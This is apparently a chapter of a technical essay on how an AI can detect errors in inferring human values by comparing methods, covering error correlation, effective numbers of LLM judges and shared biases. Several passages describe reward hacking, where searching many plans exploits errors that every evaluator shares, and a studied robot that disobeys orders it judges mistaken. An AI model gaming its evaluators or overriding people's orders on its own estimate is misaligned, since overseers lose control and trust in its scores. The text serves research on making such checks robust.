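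Developers who combine several sources of evidence about values have the same freedom, even if they don't notice it. Andrews and colleagues recommend reporting J even when nobody plans to use it as a test. Of 36 papers in a leading economics journal that used this type of estimation between 2020 and 2024, 22 had more conditions than unknowns, but only 3 of the 36 reported J or a test that uses it.

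### Warnings from within one method

An AI can sometimes detect a false assumption without a second method, when a person does something that its model rules out. Freedman and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which a person chooses an option that the robot believed they did not have. The robot has then misunderstood the person's options and should fall back on some safe default behaviour. The shopper's choice of the flashy peanuts would not reveal an error in this way, because the robot knew that packet was an option.

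In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt at a more general check. They studied a robot that infers what a person values, as a set of weights, from the person's orders, and that may disobey an order it judges to be a mistake. Assuming a generous upper limit on the size of the weights, they proved that a robot that always adopts the weights that make the orders so far most likely will follow its first order whenever some set of weights could make that order the best one. So if such a robot would refuse its first order, it must have no set of weights under which that order is best.

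Suppose a robot can set a room's heating and lighting both to low, both to medium or both to high, and codes these levels as −1, 0 and 1. It scores each setting by multiplying the heating and lighting levels by one weight each and adding the results. High is best if the weights sum to a positive number, and low is best if they sum to a negative number. No weights make medium the single best option. A person who orders medium either made a mistake or cares about something that the robot's features leave out, such as avoiding extremes.

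Because people make mistakes, one such order is weak evidence. Milli and colleagues therefore have the robot obey every order for a trial period. For each order, the robot works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first. If it would have disobeyed more than a small share of them, it concludes that it is probably missing features and continues to obey. Otherwise it begins to act on its own estimate of the person's values.

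They tested this rule in simulations with ten possible actions in each round and a trial period of ten orders. Robots that were missing features did better with the rule than without it, and robots with the right features did equally well either way. Missing features made robots less obedient than they should have been, sometimes so much that blind obedience would have served the person better. Irrelevant extra features made them more obedient, which did much less harm. The simulated people were noisily rational, so the results do not show how the rule would work with real people.

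*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) presents another early approach, which addresses a weakness in methods that track uncertainty. These methods estimate which of their value models is most likely to be right, but don't check whether any of them is. Suppose a robot arm's value models include only speed and height above the table, and a person keeps pushing the arm sideways, away from a laptop. Some combination of speed and height will explain the pushes less badly than the others, and an ordinary method will assign it a higher probability with every push. In the 2020 approach, the robot also estimates how well even its best value model explains what the person does. When the fit is poor, the robot learns less from the correction. The researchers showed this on a seven-joint robot arm, using both demonstrations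 and physical corrections.

A robot's confidence in its conclusions is a poor substitute for this kind of check. In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, some mistakes about a person's options made the robot overconfident and others made it underconfident. In one case, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at a goal, and so walked through lava to reach it. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere. Its beliefs about what the person wanted were badly wrong, even though it was less certain than it would have been with the right assumption.

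These checks all look for behaviour that the model cannot explain. Andrews and colleagues distinguish that case from one in which the model fits the data but misrepresents how the data relate to the quantity of interest. The hungry shopper is an example of the second case. A weight of 0.6 on healthiness predicts the overall share of crisps exactly, so the robot can explain every purchase and would pass any test of fit on that share. Only other evidence, such as a shopping list or a record of when the shopper last ate, could reveal the problem. But two methods that share an incomplete list of features may agree with each other while people do things that neither can explain. In that case, a check within one method detects the problem better than a comparison between the two.

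### Which method is at fault

When two methods contradict each other, the AI can estimate which is more likely to be wrong if it knows how often each one errs. Suppose both answer yes-or-no questions about what Alice wants, the method that uses her statements is wrong 10% of the time, the method that uses her behaviour is wrong 2% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

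- Only the statement method is wrong: 0.10 × 0.98 = 9.8% of questions
- Only the behaviour method is wrong: 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8% of questions

The methods therefore disagree on 11.6% of questions, and the statement method is wrong in about 84% of those cases (9.8/11.6). If both methods were wrong 10% of the time, each would be wrong in half of the disagreements, so a disagreement wouldn't indicate which one was wrong. When there are more than two possible answers, the methods can disagree and both be wrong, as happened if Alice's best flight was the $2 one.

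Although the behaviour method is the more reliable of the two, comparing it with the other method helps the AI judge how far to trust it on each question. The behaviour method is wrong 2% of the time overall, but about 16% of the time when the methods disagree and about 0.2% of the time when they agree. Its answers therefore most need checking when the methods disagree.

The calculation depends on accurate error rates, and the AI needs questions with known answers to measure them. Suppose developers test both methods on 50 such questions, and the statement method gets 5 wrong and the behaviour method gets 1 wrong. These results match the 10% and 2% error rates in the example, but the 95% confidence intervals run from about 3% to 22% for the statement method and from about 0.1% to 11% for the behaviour method, so the two could easily be equally reliable. Error rates on familiar questions may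 also be a poor guide to those on unfamiliar questions, where the methods are most likely to disagree.

Known answers are easiest to obtain in simulations, where researchers choose the true values. Gleave and colleagues used a simulated maze to test four techniques for learning rewards. One learned from reward scores and another from comparisons, and their reward functions were at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one. The other two were versions of a technique that learns from demonstrations, and their distances were 0.57 and 0.78. New AIs trained on the two closer rewards performed almost as well as one trained on the true reward, while those trained on the other two did far worse. The demonstration-based technique also trains an AI while it learns the reward, and that AI performed well in the maze, so researchers could see the fault only by comparing the learned reward with the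 true one or by training another AI on the learned reward.

A third method can help show which of the two is wrong. Suppose the AI also has a method that uses Alice's ratings of past experiences, which is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The other two disagree as before. If the ratings method agrees with the behaviour method, the probability that the statement method is wrong rises from 84% to 98%. If it agrees with the statement method, that probability falls to 38%. The two methods that agree are then probably right, but this is far from certain because the behaviour method is the most reliable of the three.

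Gleave and colleagues suggest a version of this for when nobody knows the true reward. Developers could train many reward models with different techniques and data, group them by distance, and give more credence to larger groups, since several methods arrived at a similar result. But agreement among ten models is little better evidence than one model's result if all ten learned from what Alice says in front of her friends.

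An AI can also change the conditions in which it collects evidence and see which method's answer moves. Each possible explanation of Alice's case predicts a different change:

| Suspected false assumption | What to vary | What to expect if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says what she means | Ask her in private instead of among friends | She no longer says that she prefers toast |
| Her choices reflect what she values | Let her order lunch the day before | She orders toast more often |
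| She saw every option | Point out dishes she may have missed | Her choice changes when she notices one |
| The value model includes everything she cares about | Offer dishes that the model scores equally | She consistently prefers one of them |

The AI should vary one condition at a time. If Alice orders a day ahead and also orders alone, either change could explain her switch from cake to toast. If she orders toast the day before and cake at the table, the AI still needs a normative assumption to decide which order to trust, as it did with the smoker.

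For the flights, the AI could check whether fast flights were available when Alice made her past bookings. If she took cheap, slow flights only because the fast ones were sold out, the behaviour method was wrong about her options. If fast flights were available, the AI could ask her what an hour is worth on a trip she pays for herself and on one her employer pays for. If her answers differ, her statement and her bookings may both be accurate, each for its own kind of trip, and the false assumption was that one weight applies to every trip.

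## How independent the methods' errors need to be

The calculations about which of Alice's methods was at fault assumed that the methods err independently. If they tend to fail on the same questions, many of their errors won't cause them to disagree, and their agreement will be weaker evidence than it looks.

### What independence means

Two methods have independent errors if, given the person's true values, one method's being wrong does not make the other's being wrong more likely. In symbols,

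P(both wrong | true values) = P(A wrong | true values) × P(B wrong | true values)

The condition about true values matters because two good methods will often agree just by being right. If Alice loves toast, both what she says and what she eats will show it. Independence requires only that the methods' mistakes be unrelated.

Methods can differ in their data, algorithms or developers and still make the same errors. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this kind of separateness "ontic independence" and argue that it is not enough. Alice's remarks and her restaurant bills are different data, but the same friends may influence both. A new algorithm applied to the hungry shopper's purchases will still learn from choices made while hungry. Two teams that never speak may both leave plastic waste off their lists of features.

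Methods can also share a great deal without harm. Stegenga and Menon point out that two instruments may both rely on wave optics, which is so well established that nobody need worry about it causing a common error. Similarly, Alice's two methods may use the same menu to find out which dishes exist, which is harmless if the menu is correct.

Stegenga and Menon also describe a murder case in which two clues each support a conclusion but together count against it. Half the suspects come from La Jolla. Of these, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the other suspects for each trait. A blond hair at the scene raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%, and so does a drop of type A blood. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. Stegenga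 and Menon admit that the case is contrived, but something similar could happen with values. A person who wears one brand of trainers every day probably likes them, and so does a person who praises them online, but many of those who do both may work for the brand.

### How many errors a second method reveals

Suppose two methods answer yes-or-no questions about what Alice wants, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the second method is also wrong on 10% of the questions that the first gets wrong. The methods disagree on the other 90% of those questions.

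Now suppose the errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that the methods always fail together. For two methods with the same error rate p,

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

which comes to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. The first method is wrong on 10% of questions, and on 5.5% the second makes the same mistake, so only 45% of the first method's errors show up. The general formula for this share is (1 − p)(1 − ρ).

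| Error correlation ρ | Both methods wrong | Methods disagree | Share of each method's errors that shows up | Chance of error when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 14.4% | 72% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 45% | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 3.6% | 18% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

How independent the errors need to be therefore depends on how many the AI has to catch. At this error rate, it will catch at least half if ρ is below about 0.44, and at least three quarters if ρ is below about 0.17. The best case is a slightly negative ρ (−0.11) rather than independence, because the two methods then never fail on the same question and every error shows up as a disagreement.

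Correlation also makes agreement weaker evidence. One method is 9 times as likely to conclude that Alice wants toast if she does (90%) as if she doesn't (10%). For two independent methods that both conclude this, the ratio is 9 × 9 = 81. If ρ is 0.5, the ratio is only about 16.

Disagreement reveals more errors when questions have more than two possible answers, because two methods can both be wrong and still disagree. Suppose each method is wrong on 10% of questions, the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, and they pick the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. They then make the same mistake on 3.3% of questions, compared with 5.5% when there are only two possible answers, and 67% of each method's errors show up as disagreements.

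### The effective number of methods

For a larger set of methods, a common summary is the effective number of methods, which is how many methods with independent errors would carry as much evidence as the ones in use:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the actual number of methods and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on surveys in the 1960s. A pollster learns less about a city from interviewing ten neighbours than from interviewing ten strangers, because neighbours tend to resemble one another. Likewise, averaging cancels out less of the methods' error when their errors are alike.

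| Error correlation ρ | Effective number of three methods | Limit as methods are added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The limit in the last column is 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.5, a thousand methods provide no more evidence than two independent ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) includes a related proof that, when combining language models with the same correlation between every pair, adding models need not reduce the probability of a wrong answer to zero.

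Sets of methods with the same effective number can differ in how often all the methods are wrong at once, which matters a great deal for an alarm based on divergence. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that for three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine this rate. Take three methods that are each wrong on 10% of questions, with a correlation of 0.2 between each pair's errors. Their effective number is 2.1, and each pair is wrong together on 2.8% of questions. If these questions are different for each pair, at least one method is always right, so every error shows up as divergence. If they are the same for every pair, all three methods are wrong together on 2.8% of questions, and the third method reveals none of the errors that the first two share.

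Real models seem to fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. Chen gave 67 language models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of them, compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

### Separately written programs

Engineers compared separately produced answers long before anyone proposed doing so for human values. In the Airbus A310, two programs calculated how to move the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. On the railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two control programs disagreed. These safeguards work only if the programs rarely fail together.

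Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted a version only after it had passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random cases and checked the results against a program they had good reason to trust.

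Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. But two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. Roughly half of the faults involved more than one version, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all affected programs from both universities. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding made their results wrong in borderline cases.

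Critics blamed the students' working methods. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had reached the same conclusion with 20 other programs. They also reported that some programs failed together without containing the same fault, because faults in unrelated parts of the code affected the same inputs.

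Value-inference methods could fail together in this way too. Suppose one method ignores temptation, the other ignores politeness, and both things matter mostly in restaurants. Each method is wrong on 42% of questions about restaurant meals, which make up a fifth of all questions, and on 2% of the rest. Within each group of questions, their errors are independent. Overall, each method is wrong on 10% of questions, and both are wrong on 3.6%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent across all questions. Their errors have a correlation of 0.28 even though the methods share no false assumption, and only 64% of each method's errors show up as disagreements.

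Knight and Leveson counted joint failures whether or not the versions produced the same wrong output. A simple comparison would have detected the cases where the outputs differed, so their count probably overstates how many errors an alarm would miss.

### Language models

Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, which mostly had ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more of their errors. More accurate models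 also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and architectures were different. So as value-inference methods improve, they may make fewer errors, but comparing the methods may reveal a smaller share of the errors that remain.

Many developers use panels of language models to judge other models' answers, hoping that different judges will correct one another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the effective number of independent judges was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered it to 1.93. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason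 step by step made their errors slightly more alike. The effective number was again about 2 when the judges had to pick the better of two chatbot responses, a task much closer to inferring preferences.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items. Of these unanimous answers, 90.9% were right, compared with about 99.98% if the judges' errors had been independent. Nothing in the votes would have raised suspicion about the 29 wrong answers.

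However, Kohli's figures are less discouraging for using disagreement as a warning than for deciding by majority vote. The majority was wrong on 280 items, and at least one judge dissented on about 251 of them. Treating any dissent as a warning would have caught 90% of the majority's mistakes, but it would also have meant checking some 430 items on which the majority was right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%, so the models were unanimously wrong on at most 1.6%. An AI with only three value-inference methods has fewer potential dissenters, so it would probably miss more mistakes.

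People's errors seem to be less alike than models' errors. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same kinds of item, assuming that annotators are interchangeable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

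Newer models show the same tendency. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses is better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Between leading models and small open-weight ones, the correlation was 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on this dataset, compared with 93.3% for the vote of the three strongest judges.

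A weak judge may still be better than a second strong judge at revealing a strong judge's errors. Suppose the first judge is wrong 8% of the time, and take the other inputs from Hossain and colleagues' averages. A second strong judge, whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the first's, would reveal about 40% of the first judge's errors and raise false alarms on 3% of questions. A weak judge that is wrong 34% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.07, would reveal about 55% but raise false alarms on 30%. The choice depends on whether missed errors or unnecessary checks do more harm.

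In a warning similar to Chen's, Hossain and colleagues say that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

### Whether different kinds of method are independent enough

These experiments compared many instances of one kind of method, either programs written to the same specification or language models. Behaviour, statements and reflection are different kinds of evidence that tend to mislead in different ways. A craving probably distorts what someone buys more than what they write on a shopping list. The correlation between the errors of behavioural inference, stated preferences and idealisation may therefore be well below 0.5, but researchers have hardly begun to measure it.

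The philosopher of science Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several independent methods reach it. If three methods each have an independent 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all three mislead is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Wimsatt warned that robustness is illusory when people wrongly assume the methods are independent.

Agreement between methods misled biologists about the mesosome, a supposed structure inside bacteria. In the 1950s and 1960s they saw it under both light and electron microscopes, and in samples preserved in several ways. Most scientists now think that preparing the samples created it. Stegenga and Menon trace the agreement to a preparation technique the observations shared. The two kinds of microscope work on different physical principles, but that didn't protect against an error introduced while preparing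 the samples.

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that a new method adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier methods left open, even if it is otherwise similar to them. The main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed it in the pollen of one plant and suspected that the grains' unusual size and shape might be responsible. He then saw the same motion in other pollens, which ruled that out, and in powdered minerals, which ruled out any explanation based on living matter. The experiments differed in little except the particles, so their possible errors were far from independent.

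Suppose Alice's statements and her restaurant orders both suggest that she prefers toast, but she could be trying to impress her friends. Reading her facial expressions at the same dinners would be a very different method, but it wouldn't rule out that explanation, because she could be smiling for her friends' benefit too. Asking her the same question again when she is alone would be a tiny change, but it could rule the explanation out. On Schupbach's account, an AI should therefore choose its next method by considering what else could explain the agreement so far.

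This account helps only with rival explanations that someone has thought of. Armstrong saw the same limit in patching methods one problem at a time. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, also questions how far the account applies when the methods are models rather than experiments. That doubt is relevant here because every value-inference method contains a simplified model of how people's values affect what they do, say or conclude.

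Another difficulty is that different kinds of evidence often conflict. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, gives the example of how influenza spreads. Doctors' experience suggested that people catch it only through close contact, while mathematical models and some experiments suggested that it could also travel through the air. Scientists have no systematic way to combine such findings, and Stegenga calls robustness "worse than useless" in these cases. Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, answers this criticism with examples from clinical research.

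The objection has less force against using disagreement as an alarm, since an alarm is meant to detect conflicts. Wimsatt had already suggested using mismatches to recalibrate measuring instruments. But if people's behaviour, statements and reflection conflict most of the time, an AI learns little from each new conflict. Choosing methods that differ more may also make their errors more independent but make the methods less likely to measure the same thing. Some of the extra disagreements would then come from conflicts between a person's values rather than from a faulty method.

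Methods of different kinds can also lose their independence when developers tune one to match another. Stegenga notes that scientists often calibrate new techniques against existing ones, so some of the agreement between them comes from the calibration. Milli's work on Twitter used clicks on "don't show me this" to estimate what likes and replies reveal about users' values, so those estimates could not be used to check the clicks independently. Idealisation can have the same problem, because any model of a person's mind must rely on what the person does and says.

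An AI cannot measure the correlation between two methods' errors by counting how often the methods disagree, because different correlations can produce the same disagreement rate. Two methods that are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, with an error correlation of 0.5, will disagree on 9% of the questions. Two methods that are each wrong on 4.7%, with independent errors, will also disagree on 9%. But the first two methods are both wrong on 5.5% of questions, and the second two on only 0.2%.

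Measuring the correlation between the methods' errors, like measuring their error rates, requires questions with known answers, and a small test can't reliably distinguish correlated errors from independent ones. If two methods are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, 91% of 50-question tests will have at most one question that both get wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 23% of tests will still have at most one. The problem is worse when errors must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that has to be reliable enough to protect lives.

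The known answers may also contain the methods' mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one language model's answers to grade other models, errors the models shared with it were marked correct, so models less accurate than the grader were overrated. If developers get their answers about values from people who make the same mistakes as the methods, they will likewise count some of the methods' shared errors as correct, and the methods will look more independent than they are.

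## Errors that all the methods share

Suppose a doctor has wrongly told Alice that she is allergic to an ingredient in cake. She stops eating cake and says she doesn't want any. An AI that simulates her reflection will probably take the allergy from her medical record, so the simulated Alice will turn cake down too. Her behaviour, statements and simulated reflection all favour toast over cake, and they would still do so if the AI collected ten times as much data.

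An error that every method makes equally causes no disagreement, so an AI needs other evidence to find it. When errors are only partly correlated across methods, some of them still cause disagreement.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study panels of language-model judges and reward models, but their algebra applies to any methods that score options. They split the score that method j gives to option a into three parts:

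rⱼ(a) = q(a) + bⱼ + eⱼ(a)

Here q(a) is the option's true quality, and the offset bⱼ is the constant amount by which a method scores every option too high or too low. Only the error eⱼ(a) can change which option comes first, because it varies between options.

Leaving out the offsets, the methods' average score is q(a) + ē(a), where q(a) is the true quality and ē(a) is the methods' average error. Subtracting this average from one method's score cancels q(a) and leaves eⱼ(a) − ē(a). Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement as the average of the squares of these differences, so it depends only on how the methods' errors differ from one another.

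Suppose three methods score toast and cake for Alice. The table compares two hypotheses, with each method's error listed in the same order as the scores:

| | Toast | Cake |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from behaviour, statements and reflection | 8, 9, 7 | 5, 4, 6 |
| If the allergy is real: true value | 8 | 5 |
| Errors | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 |
| If the allergy is a mistake: true value | 5 | 8 |
| Errors | +3, +4, +2 | −3, −4, −2 |

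Under both hypotheses, the true values and errors add up to the same scores, and the disagreement is the same, at 0.67 for each dish. But toast is the better choice under the first hypothesis and cake under the second.

The same construction works for any set of scores. Adding any adjustment h(a) that averages zero across the options to the true quality, and subtracting it from every method's error, leaves the scores unchanged, so anything an AI calculates from them is also unchanged. In the example, h is −3 for toast and +3 for cake. Afrin and Shihab conclude that only outside evidence or an extra assumption can identify a shared error. Judging the first hypothesis more plausible because its errors are smaller requires an assumption about how good the methods are, which the scores cannot confirm.

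Low disagreement can even accompany a high risk of error. Suppose each method's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part uⱼ, all independent of one another. For J methods,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

For example, a panel of three methods might have no shared error and an individual error variance of 9. Its expected disagreement is 6, and its average error has a variance of 3. A second panel of three methods, with a shared error variance of 9 and an individual error variance of 0.3, has an expected disagreement of 0.2, but its average error has a variance of 9.1. An AI that preferred the panel with less disagreement would choose the second, even though the variance of its average error is about three times as large.

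### Where shared errors come from

Behaviour, statements and reflection all come from the same person, so a false belief can distort all three. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's reports of their health with their diagnostic test results. The self-reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease. Someone who doesn't know they have high blood pressure will say they are well, buy no medicine, and have no reason to think about getting treated, so an AI may conclude that they don't want treatment. Idealisation is supposed to correct false beliefs, but the AI can only give the simulated person facts that it has.

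Manipulation can change people's reasons as well as their answers. During a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013) asked voters about issues that divided the two main coalitions, secretly altered the answers to put each voter in the opposite camp, then asked the voters to explain their views. The voters detected no more than 22% of the altered answers. In two later experiments, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, 2018) found that people's attitudes can change lastingly when they falsely believe they gave an answer and then reason in support of it. If the person's choices change as well, an AI will find that their answers, arguments and behaviour all agree.

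The effect is not universal. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) used the same technique in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about altered answers, even when they had not noticed the alteration. Asking people how sure they are might therefore reveal some manipulation that their answers alone would not.

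Deprivation can lower people's expectations, so those with little education and poor health services may regard treatable illness as normal. In *Health*, the economist Sen (2002) contrasts patients' perceptions of their health with what outsiders observe, and warns that self-reported illness can be extremely misleading. He compared Kerala, the Indian state where people lived longest but reported a great deal of illness, with Bihar, where lives were shorter but people reported less. Kerala's reported rate was still the highest in India in 2018, at 294 cases per 1,000 people compared with 79 nationally, according to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*.

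This comparison is weaker evidence than Onur and Velamuri's because some of Kerala's extra illness may be real, since people who live longer have more time to develop chronic diseases. Still, someone who has never had decent medical care may not seek it, ask for it or imagine it when they reflect. But adapting to hardship is not always an error. A person may have come to enjoy a life that outsiders pity, and an AI that "corrected" their values would wrong them.

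Ordinary habits of choice can also affect what people say and what they do in the same way. Researchers have found several odd patterns both in surveys and in real choices:

| Pattern | In surveys | In real choices |
|---|---|---|
| An inferior option makes a similar, better one more popular | Support for one plan to improve a lake rose from 52% to 70% when researchers added a plan that was worse in both respects | The share of people who took an elegant pen instead of $6 rose from 36% to 46% when researchers added an ugly pen |
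| A yes-or-no question about a set price produces higher values than a list of prices | $91 against $46 for better river flows in the Grand Canyon | $86 against $36 in donations for wind power |
| People value a small good more when they see it before a larger bundle | A small improvement to a campus lake | A pack of orange juice, at $2.40 against $1.67 |

People also ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In an experiment that Knetsch and Sinden published in 1984, half of one group paid $2 to keep a lottery ticket, but 76% of another group refused to sell theirs for $2. Since the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, about half should have refused. A later analysis of more than 200 comparisons could not rule out that the gap is the same size for real and hypothetical choices.

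Some economists see these parallels as a defence of surveys, because they suggest that surveys capture how people really choose. The parallels also mean that an AI that compares statements with behaviour can miss errors that affect both. If a shop and a questionnaire both include the ugly pen, both methods will overrate the elegant one. The experiments mostly involved different people and different goods, so they don't show how strongly the two errors are correlated in any one person. Some of the patterns may not be errors, since people may genuinely care more about things they already own.

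Shared errors can also come from the value models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained five models to check whether a summary was consistent with the original article. A summary that says less has fewer chances to contradict the article, and the models did not score how informative it was. When a summariser was trained to score well on any one of the five models, or on their average, its summaries rapidly became shorter and left out numbers.

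Methods can also share errors because a single language model interprets all their evidence. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. The reward models scored one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer's Llama-based model gave its top score to "Freedom" and its Gemma-based model to "Love", even though the developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

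Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of models. More preference data narrowed the difference between Llama and Gemma, but largely overcoming it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. With a third base model, Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000 comparisons.

In the example of the person torn between career and family, a language model biased towards achievement might interpret late nights at work as ambition and "family comes first" as politeness, then simulate a reflective version of the person who chooses the promotion. The three methods would agree because the same bias produced all three results.

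### Why searching for approved plans makes this worse

Suppose one plan in a thousand exploits an error that all the methods share, and scores higher than any plan that doesn't. If an AI picks the best of ten random plans, there is a 1% chance that at least one of them exploits the error. The chance is about 10% with a hundred plans, 63% with a thousand and 99% with five thousand. Whenever such a plan is present, the AI chooses it, and the methods show no disagreement that would reveal the error.

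Discarding plans on which the methods disagree removes bad plans that only some of the methods rate as good. It doesn't solve the problem of shared errors, because any bad plan that all the methods rate as good will remain.

Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on how much an AI can overrate the option it chooses. If it picks the option with the highest average score out of K, then, leaving out the constant offset,

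expected overstatement ≤ √(2v ln K)

where ln is the natural logarithm and v measures the spread of the methods' average error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, v is the variance. The proof starts from the fact that the chosen option's error cannot exceed M, the largest of the K errors. For any positive number λ,

exp(λE[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)] ≤ K × exp(λ²v/2)

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards. The second holds because the exponential of the largest error is no greater than the sum of all K exponentials, and each of these averages at most exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[M] ≤ (ln K)/λ + λv/2. The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln K / v), which gives the result.

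The AI may also miss a better option. The expected loss of quality compared with the best of the K options is at most twice as large, because the chosen option's error may be very high and the best option's very low.

The table shows the limit on overstatement when each method's error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1:

| Options searched | One method | Three methods, independent errors | Three methods, correlation 0.5 | Unlimited methods, correlation 0.5 |
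|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

The limit rises by only 41% when the number of options grows from a thousand to a million. But adding methods can't offset this growth indefinitely when their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, an AI that searches a million options with infinitely many methods has the same limit as an AI that searches a thousand options with one method.

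These figures are upper limits, and the actual overstatement is usually smaller because good options also score well. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 combinations of settings, average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12%.

The proof assumes that very large errors are rare, as they are in a normal distribution. A shared error that is usually tiny but occasionally enormous may violate this assumption or require a much larger v. The result extends to a search that learns from earlier scores only if very large errors remain equally rare as it learns. Afrin and Shihab say that the result does not fully cover training, in which the AI changes and may start producing options unlike those developers used to test the methods.

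### What happened when researchers combined reward models

Reward hacking is when a system earns a higher score without doing better at what people want. Researchers initially hoped that using several reward models would prevent it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and five smaller reward models learned from the labels.

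In some experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement. They then had a system pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. When they combined the five scores cautiously, for example by using the lowest, reward hacking practically disappeared. A plain average did not prevent it when some labels were wrong.

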